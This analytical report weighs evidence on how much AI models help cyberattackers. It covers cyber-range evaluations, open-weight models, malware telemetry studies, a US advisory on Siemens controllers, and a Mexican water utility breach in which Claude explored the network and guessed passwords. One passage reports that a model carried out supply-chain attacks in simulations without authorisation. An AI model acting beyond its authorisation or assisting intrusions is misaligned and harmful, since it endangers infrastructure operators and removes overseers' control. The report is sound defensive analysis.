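The AI Security Institute tests models from several companies on the same ranges, so its results are easier to compare. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

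Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 finished three, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

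The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The results from a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, are stronger evidence. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, while the newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts.

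The earlier failure showed little about industrial skills, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it could properly attempt the industrial part. GPT-5.5 had the same problem. The later success shows that a model can get through both parts of at least one simulated site. PLCBench, which has many more runs, remains better evidence of how models behave at the controller.

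The institute also tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. The estimate is least certain for long tasks, because only six tasks in the set take experts eight hours or more. The human times are a step towards a baseline, but they don't measure how much faster an expert or a novice would be with the model's help.

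### Models that anyone can download

Refusals, monitoring and account bans work best when a company runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor or withdraw private copies. Users can also often undo the training that makes the model refuse requests.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

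The gap was wider on the 32-step attack, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cyber tasks even when it was new. A gap of "4 to 7 months" therefore seems too short for DeepSeek on long attacks. But a full-length DeepSeek run cost only about $1.19 at the developer's prices, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.6.

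The models that GLM-5.2 roughly matched on short tasks included GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had decided needed High safeguards. Four months after that decision, anyone could download GLM-5.2 and run it without the safeguards that depend on hosting.

This changes the calculation of remaining uplift, because attackers whom a hosted model turns away can use an open one. If p_open is their chance of success with it,

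remaining uplift = (1 − b) × (p_AI − p₀) + b × (p_open − p₀)

If p_open is 20%, the earlier invented figures give a remaining uplift of 15.5 points instead of 2. Safeguards on the hosted model still help, but they mostly withhold only the best model's advantage over the best open one.

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reports that it has instead strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February.

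Hosted safeguards therefore give defenders time. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027. The institute cautions that open models may not reproduce the recent jumps on the same schedule. Even seven months is short for an industrial plant that has to wait for a planned shutdown to update its controllers.

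### The dispute over undefended ranges

The main objection to the range results is that nobody was defending the networks. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

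Defenders could greatly reduce the chance that a long attack succeeds. Suppose they had a 5% chance (another invented figure) of spotting and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps. Only 0.95³², or about 19%, of otherwise successful attacks would finish, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. But an attacker who tried the same attack on 100 similar companies would still expect to succeed at about 12. Whether 12% is reassuring depends on how many targets an attacker can afford to try, and AI agents make each attempt cheaper.

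Kaspersky researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, describe many recent attempts against industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". This is a good reason to doubt that a model's high score on a cyber range translates directly into damage, but attackers may not stay clumsy, because a better model might supply the skill they lack.

The opposing view is that waiting for clear proof of harm would leave too little time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has testified that current models pose "credible risks" to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Its members have an interest in being seen as powerful and responsible, so its testimony deserves some caution. But the AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, also urges organisations to strengthen their defences now, though it admits that its tests do not show how well models would perform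 against defended systems.

The argument against waiting is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies if the release turns out to be a mistake. It is weaker for hosted models, whose developers can tighten safeguards or withdraw access when they see misuse, though some damage may already be done.

Better tests could settle part of the disagreement. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) pits an attacking agent with no map of the internal network against a defending agent. GPT-6 Astra has since beaten the automated protection on the AI Security Institute's hardened range, so the objection now applies mainly to networks where staff respond to alarms. In September 2026 the institute also reported that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without authorisation, more often than earlier OpenAI models. That behaviour is dangerous, but it is a separate issue from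 how much a model helps an attacker. For industrial sites, the most useful next test would be a range with real controllers and operators who can notice a rising tank level and intervene.

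## Evidence from malware collections and real attacks

Company and government tests estimate what a model could do for an attacker, but not how often attackers use one. Security companies have some evidence of actual use from telemetry, the records their products send back of what they find on customers' computers. One company searched its telemetry up to June 2025 for malware linked to AI and found very little. Fourteen months after that date, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers.

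### Twelve files out of 405

For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware files with some link to AI, sometimes a slight one. The collection includes ransomware that calls a language model and cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. The team then searched customers' telemetry and found 12 of the files (3.0%) on customers' computers. Records of files forwarded for analysis contained about 15 to 20 of the 405.

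Most of the others fell into three groups. The largest was research code that demonstrates a technique, such as ransomware that demands payment to an address nobody could collect from. Security teams had uploaded the second group to check whether their defences recognised publicly reported AI malware. The third was ordinary malware that posed as an AI product and used AI only as a lure.

Some of the clues used in this sorting are better evidence of who uploaded a file than of who wrote it. Unit 42 treats folder names containing "research" or "analysis" as a sign of research code, but an analyst who found real malware on a client's computer might use the same names. The files in the defence tests were copies of reported malware, and criminals may have written some of the originals.

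The 12 files that reached customers belong to five malware families. Most are variants of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several research teams believe its developer wrote partly with a language model. Unit 42 reports seven FunkSec variants in its text but lists eight in its table. Only eight fits the total of 12, because the table lists four other files.

Those four have a weaker connection to AI. Unit 42 included one only because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures. Another is a fake recipe app that Unit 42 classifies as a "trojanized AI application". A third poses as a Dropbox installer. Unit 42 says attackers use AI to produce such installers quickly, but gives no evidence that they did so for this one. The last is a known information stealer, delivered at the end of an infection chain in which attackers had reportedly used AI. The evidence that a model helped write malware that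 reached a customer therefore comes mainly from FunkSec.

Unit 42 also thinks that seven FunkSec builds in six days suggest help from a language model. This is weak evidence, because a developer can change a setting and compile a new build in minutes. The evidence would be stronger if Unit 42 had reported how much the code changed between builds and how often other ransomware developers produce new ones.

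The 3% figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for ordinary malware. If only 3% of all the files in public malware collections appear on these customers' computers, AI-linked malware is no rarer than the rest. The figure also doesn't measure the share of attacks that involve AI. To estimate that, Unit 42 would have had to start with all the malware on customers' computers and work out how much of it AI had helped to write. Counting files also doesn't show how far each one spread. The fake recipe app alone appeared at more than 50 organisations.

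The search could also miss many files, because Unit 42 identified each one by its hash, a fingerprint that changes completely if a single character in the file changes. If an attacker had a model write a new variant for every victim, each variant would have a new hash, and a search for the 405 known hashes would find none of them.

The dates of the records matter even more. The study is dated August 2026, but its 3% comes from records of customers' computers that run from December 2024 to June 2025, so malware that appeared later could not be in them. Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the 405 files are newer. If half were (an invented share), the 12 would be about 6% of the files that could have turned up.

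All 12 files triggered alerts, and Unit 42 concludes that existing defences detect AI-written malware by the same behaviour as other malware. That is plausible, but Palo Alto Networks sells those defences, and the collection contained only files that somebody had already recognised as malware. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the defences would detect malware that nobody has recognised yet.

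### Emoji, comments and 22,331 files

Arctic Wolf, another security company, searched malware repositories, rather than customers' computers, for files with signs of AI authorship. Its rules matched 22,331 files from February 2025 to February 2026, 55 times as many as Unit 42 collected. These files look AI-written, but they did not necessarily reach a victim.

Two of Arctic Wolf's rules look for emoji in code, and they produced 39% of the matches. Other rules look for more comments than code, leftover chatbot disclaimers, or keys that let a program call a language model. These clues are reasonable, since chatbots tend to explain their code at length, but people also write emoji and long comments. Arctic Wolf does not report how often its rules flag human-written code. Its analysts read 92 files, or 0.4% of the total, but they chose them for variety and distinctive clues, so their review can't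 be used to estimate that error rate.

Even a small error rate matters when most files are human-written. If a is the share of files that AI wrote, s the share of those that the rules catch, and f the share of human-written files that the rules flag by mistake, then

share of matches that AI wrote = s · a / (s · a + f · (1 − a))

A count of AI-written files can be roughly correct even when many of the files in it are wrong. Suppose that AI wrote 5% of 100,000 files, and that the rules catch half of those and wrongly flag 2% of the human-written files (these figures are invented). The rules then flag 2,500 AI-written files and 1,900 human-written ones, so only 57% of the matches are right. The total of 4,400 is still close to the true 5,000, because the 1,900 false matches offset most of the 2,500 missed files.

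Rules like these miss AI-written malware when an attacker deletes the comments or asks the model for plain code. Compiling a program also removes its comments, and the 92 files that Arctic Wolf's analysts read were all scripts, which keep them. Careful attackers probably leave fewer traces, so the AI-written malware that researchers find may underrepresent skilled attackers. Trained classifiers aren't an easy solution either. Rashid and colleagues built one that was nearly perfect, but found that it was separating scripts from software libraries.

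Some traces are much stronger evidence than emoji. Arctic Wolf found citation markers in the middle of code, in a format that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek uses when it searches the web. A person would have little reason to type them. Other scripts tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows password-stealing program, as if it were a Python library, which stops the script with an error before it does anything harmful. The mistake suggests that the author copied a model's output without understanding it, though a confused beginner could make the same mistake without a model.

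Arctic Wolf concludes that AI has let people build malware they lacked the skill to write themselves. Its main evidence is that it could trace only 1.4% of the files, about 310, to known groups or targeted attacks. It attributes the rest to "unknown or lower-skill actors", but an unknown author may be highly skilled. Arctic Wolf also gives no comparable figure for ordinary malware, and nobody tested what these authors could have written without a model.

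The company also describes a "step-change" in malware after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Its monthly count rose from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, but there are no counts from before the release for comparison. After that, the count varied between about 1,300 and 2,500 a month without steady growth, and it was lower in February 2026 than in March 2025. The use of AI may have levelled off, or newer models may leave fewer of the traces that the rules detect.

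Arctic Wolf calls 39% of the files evasive or newly constructed, and signature-based antivirus products detected none of them. Some may be new malware, and others may be broken or harmless scripts that happened to match a rule. Arctic Wolf sells security products, and much of its report describes how well they performed against a selection of the files.

### An exploit with an invented severity score

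Google has better evidence of some uses of AI because attackers use its own model, Gemini, so the company can see their requests directly and doesn't have to infer AI use from the style of the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, draws on Gemini activity, the company's investigations of break-ins and its research on malware. It reports, for example, that a North Korean group known as APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits for them.

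In the report's most prominent case, Google inferred that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which they planned to use in a mass attack. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google believes this is the first zero-day exploit it has found that an attacker developed with AI. It warned the software's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

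Google does not think the criminals used Gemini, so it had no record of their prompts. It has "high confidence" that they used some model because the script contained textbook-style formatting, many explanatory comments and a made-up severity score. The score is the most convincing clue, because security organisations assign such scores to published flaws and nobody had published this one.

These clues are good evidence that a model helped write the script, but not that it found the flaw. Google believes a model did both, and bases the second claim on the kind of flaw involved. The programmer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and Google argues that language models are good at noticing such errors while traditional scanning tools miss them. That makes the claim plausible, but people find such errors too. A criminal might have found the flaw by reading the code and then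 asked a model to write the script.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls this the first confirmed case, which is stronger than Google's wording. It also reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with their use of the exploit, which Google's post does not mention. If so, the case is evidence that AI helped someone prepare an attack, but much weaker evidence that it helped them succeed.

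Malware that contacts a model while it runs leaves clearer evidence of model use, because the request is in its code. PROMPTSPY, a program that gives attackers control of Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

In two other programs, used against Ukrainian organisations, Google found filler code that a language model had probably written to make them look harmless. One program checks 32 times whether daylight saving time is in effect. The other weakens its disguise by including comments that identify parts of the code as unused.

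Google sells security services and Gemini, so it has commercial reasons both to emphasize and to play down attackers' use of AI. Its report promotes its AI tools for finding and repairing flaws. But Google also reports that attackers mostly use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting, which is a less dramatic finding than the zero-day.

### The US warning about Siemens controllers

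On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), also known as AA26-231A (Paganini, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*, 2026). The agencies warn that unidentified attackers are using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States, and call this "an active threat" rather than a theoretical one.

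According to the agencies, the attackers use internet scanning services to find exposed controllers that run outdated software or have weak protection. They then read and write values on the controllers with Python scripts that are disguised as monitoring tools and built on snap7, the public Siemens library. These are client scripts in the terms used for the laboratory tests, although the agencies add that such tools can also reach the control logic.

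The agencies assess that the activity is "likely intended" as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. The attackers appear to be learning how particular sites work and testing their methods on particular controller models. Most of the harms in the advisory, such as damaged equipment and disabled safety systems, are potential. The agencies report no damage and give no number of victims. Ampyx Cyber's *Siemens S7 PLC Advisory AA26-231A* (2026), a consultancy's article dated two months later, on 22 October, still described the activity as probing.

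The advisory's most important claim about uplift is that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts. The agencies published no evidence for it. They didn't include a script, name a model, explain how they knew that AI wrote the code, or compare the attackers' speed with anyone else's. They may have good evidence that they can't release, such as intercepted messages or records from an AI company. Their judgment deserves more weight than an anonymous claim, but outsiders can't check how much skill the attackers had or how much time they saved.

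A competent programmer can also write this kind of script without AI, so a model would be much more help to someone who can't program. Siemens controllers are an easy target for models in one respect, because the most common error in Rashid and colleagues' audit, using snap7 for another vendor's controller, can't arise when the target is a Siemens controller.

### Iran and sabotage in the press reports

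Some news reports claimed more than the agencies did. Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* opens by saying the agencies attributed the activity to Iranian hackers, but later acknowledges that they didn't say where the attacks came from. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* is more accurate on this point.

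The confusion probably comes from other warnings. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs* says US agencies reported in April 2026 that people linked to Iran had attacked Rockwell controllers, some of whom had changed project files and the data shown to operators. A later update extended the warning to Siemens and Schneider controllers. Iranian attackers could also be behind the activity in the August advisory, but the agencies do not make that connection.

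TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* correctly reports that the attackers are unidentified, but its headline describes attacks on infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale", and the agencies give no measure of scale. The article also mentions a separate July attack, with signs of Iranian involvement, on the operational technology of 30 Minnesota water systems. Its inclusion in an article about AI-written scripts is not evidence that the July attackers used AI.

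An executive at the security company Illumio told SC Media that small utilities could not be expected to fight "automated, AI-driven attacks" alone. He may be right about their resources, but the agencies describe people using AI to write scripts. They do not describe an AI agent choosing targets and attacking by itself, which the agents in PLCBench did once given a goal.

### A break-in at a Mexican water utility

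Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker broke into a series of Mexican government organisations and the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit Security recovered material from servers the attacker controlled, which revealed the use of AI, according to Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026). Gambit then asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the attack on the utility.

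Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, most of them AI-generated attack scripts. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, planning steps, writing tools, and revising them when they failed. One of its Python programs, which the attacker used after getting into a network, grew to 17,000 lines and 49 modules. OpenAI's models processed the data the attacker collected and produced structured reports in Spanish.

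In January, after getting into the utility's office network, the attacker asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between industrial equipment and the office network, and identified it as a possible route to the utility's operational technology. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had planned to attack industrial systems or knew much about them. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them on the server's login page.

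None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the industrial network. Dragos writes that Claude developed a "viable access pathway", which seems overstated because the route ended at a login page. The PLCBench experiments began with network access to a controller, which the attacker never gained.

The case is good evidence that a model can recognise an industrial system that its user wasn't looking for. Dragos points out that many more attackers understand ordinary computers than understand industrial equipment. If models alert the larger group to industrial systems, more people may try to attack them, which Murray and colleagues would count as volume uplift. But the attempt failed before anyone needed to know how a pump or valve worked, so it offers little support for an outside analyst's view, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), that attackers "no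 longer need" specialised industrial knowledge.

OpenAI disputes how much its models contributed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, a spokesperson says the attacker carried out the campaign with other companies' models and used GPT-4.1 in parallel to analyse and summarise stolen material. OpenAI banned the accounts and noted that defenders also use models for this sort of analysis. OpenAI's account mostly agrees with Dragos's.

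Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* quotes Gambit's chief strategy officer describing thousands of reports with instructions for the attacker on which systems to attack next. The article identifies the model that wrote them as ChatGPT. If that identification is right, OpenAI's model did more than summarise. Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved.

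Accounts of the wider campaign differ on other basic facts. Gambit counts nine government agencies among the victims, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations plus the utility. Check Point attributes the campaign to a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes it to a small group. The number of attackers affects any estimate of uplift, since the same results would be more impressive from one person than from a group. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

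The investigators also had products to sell. Gambit announced $61 million in funding at about the time it published its first findings, and Dragos recommends the kind of industrial network monitoring it sells. But Dragos also states that the models provided no new industrial attack techniques, and that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Dragos would probably have omitted these statements if it only wanted to frighten customers.

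### Why so little of this appears in telemetry

Unit 42's rare files and the agencies' urgent warning are compatible because they concern different periods and different kinds of evidence.

| Source | Period | What it examined | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Telemetry to June 2025 | 405 known files on customers' computers | New variants, later malware and attacks that leave no file |
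| Arctic Wolf | February 2025 to February 2026 | 22,331 files in malware repositories | AI-written code without obvious traces |
| Google | Published May 2026 | Gemini activity, break-ins and malware | Most use of other companies' models |
| Dragos | December 2025 to February 2026 | More than 350 files from one campaign | How typical the campaign was |
| US agencies | Published August 2026 | Activity against Siemens controllers | Unknown, because they do not describe their evidence |

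The dates explain part of the difference. Unit 42's telemetry ended six months before the Mexican campaign began and predates the agents in RAND's follow-up, so the 3% figure would not reflect a rise in AI-assisted attacks in 2026.

A client script also runs on the attacker's own computer, so it need not leave a file on any computer at the plant, and controllers usually can't run the security software that collects telemetry like Unit 42's. The scripts in the US advisory could therefore have been common in 2025 without adding any files to the 12.

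Even when defenders record an attack, they may find no sign of AI. The Mexican utility's systems could have recorded many failed logins, but those would look much the same whether a person or Claude had chosen the passwords. Gambit learned about the models from the attacker's servers, which investigators seldom obtain. Most AI use in attacks probably goes unrecorded for this reason, though nobody knows how much.

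Some counts of AI malware are also too high because they include research code, defence tests and malware that only uses an AI product's name. Unit 42 is right to separate these from real attacks.

### Use is easier to prove than uplift

When investigators find a model's instructions and output on an attacker's server, there is no serious doubt that the attacker used AI. Uplift is harder to establish because nobody can see how the same attack would have gone without AI. In the Mexican case, Dragos writes that Claude reduced days or weeks of work to hours, but it doesn't report timing people on the same work. The estimate is better than a guess because it comes from specialists who have seen many intrusions. Specialists can still misjudge this kind of comparison, and Forescout conceded that its own researcher might have worked faster without AI.

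Cybersecurity Dive reports Gambit's finding that the attackers in the Mexican campaign broke into several of the organisations by manual methods. They evidently had some skill without AI, so it may have helped them mainly to work faster or attack more targets. To estimate how much it helped, investigators would need to know how long the manual break-ins took and whether those targets were easier. If the attackers used AI only for the harder targets, simply comparing the manual and AI-assisted break-ins would understate how useful it was.

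Published incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Investigators are more likely to write about an attack in which AI did something striking than one in which it was no help, and failed attempts may never be noticed. But attackers who use AI well may hide it, so their attacks are not counted as involving AI. These biases work in opposite directions, and collecting more case studies will not show which is larger.

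Attackers' behaviour is indirect evidence that they find the models useful. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who automate account creation, pool access to several companies' models and exploit free trials. They probably wouldn't go to this trouble if the models didn't help them. But a tool that only saved skilled attackers time would also be worth the trouble, so this doesn't show that AI lets anyone carry out an attack they couldn't have carried out before.

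Security companies could produce better estimates from records they already have. Dragos says that Claude identified the utility's industrial system within hours, and that people usually take considerably longer. If Dragos published the times from its earlier investigations, grouped by network size and the attacker's apparent experience, readers could see how unusual the Mexican case was. Unit 42 could likewise compare how quickly FunkSec developed with how quickly ransomware developed before language models were widely available.
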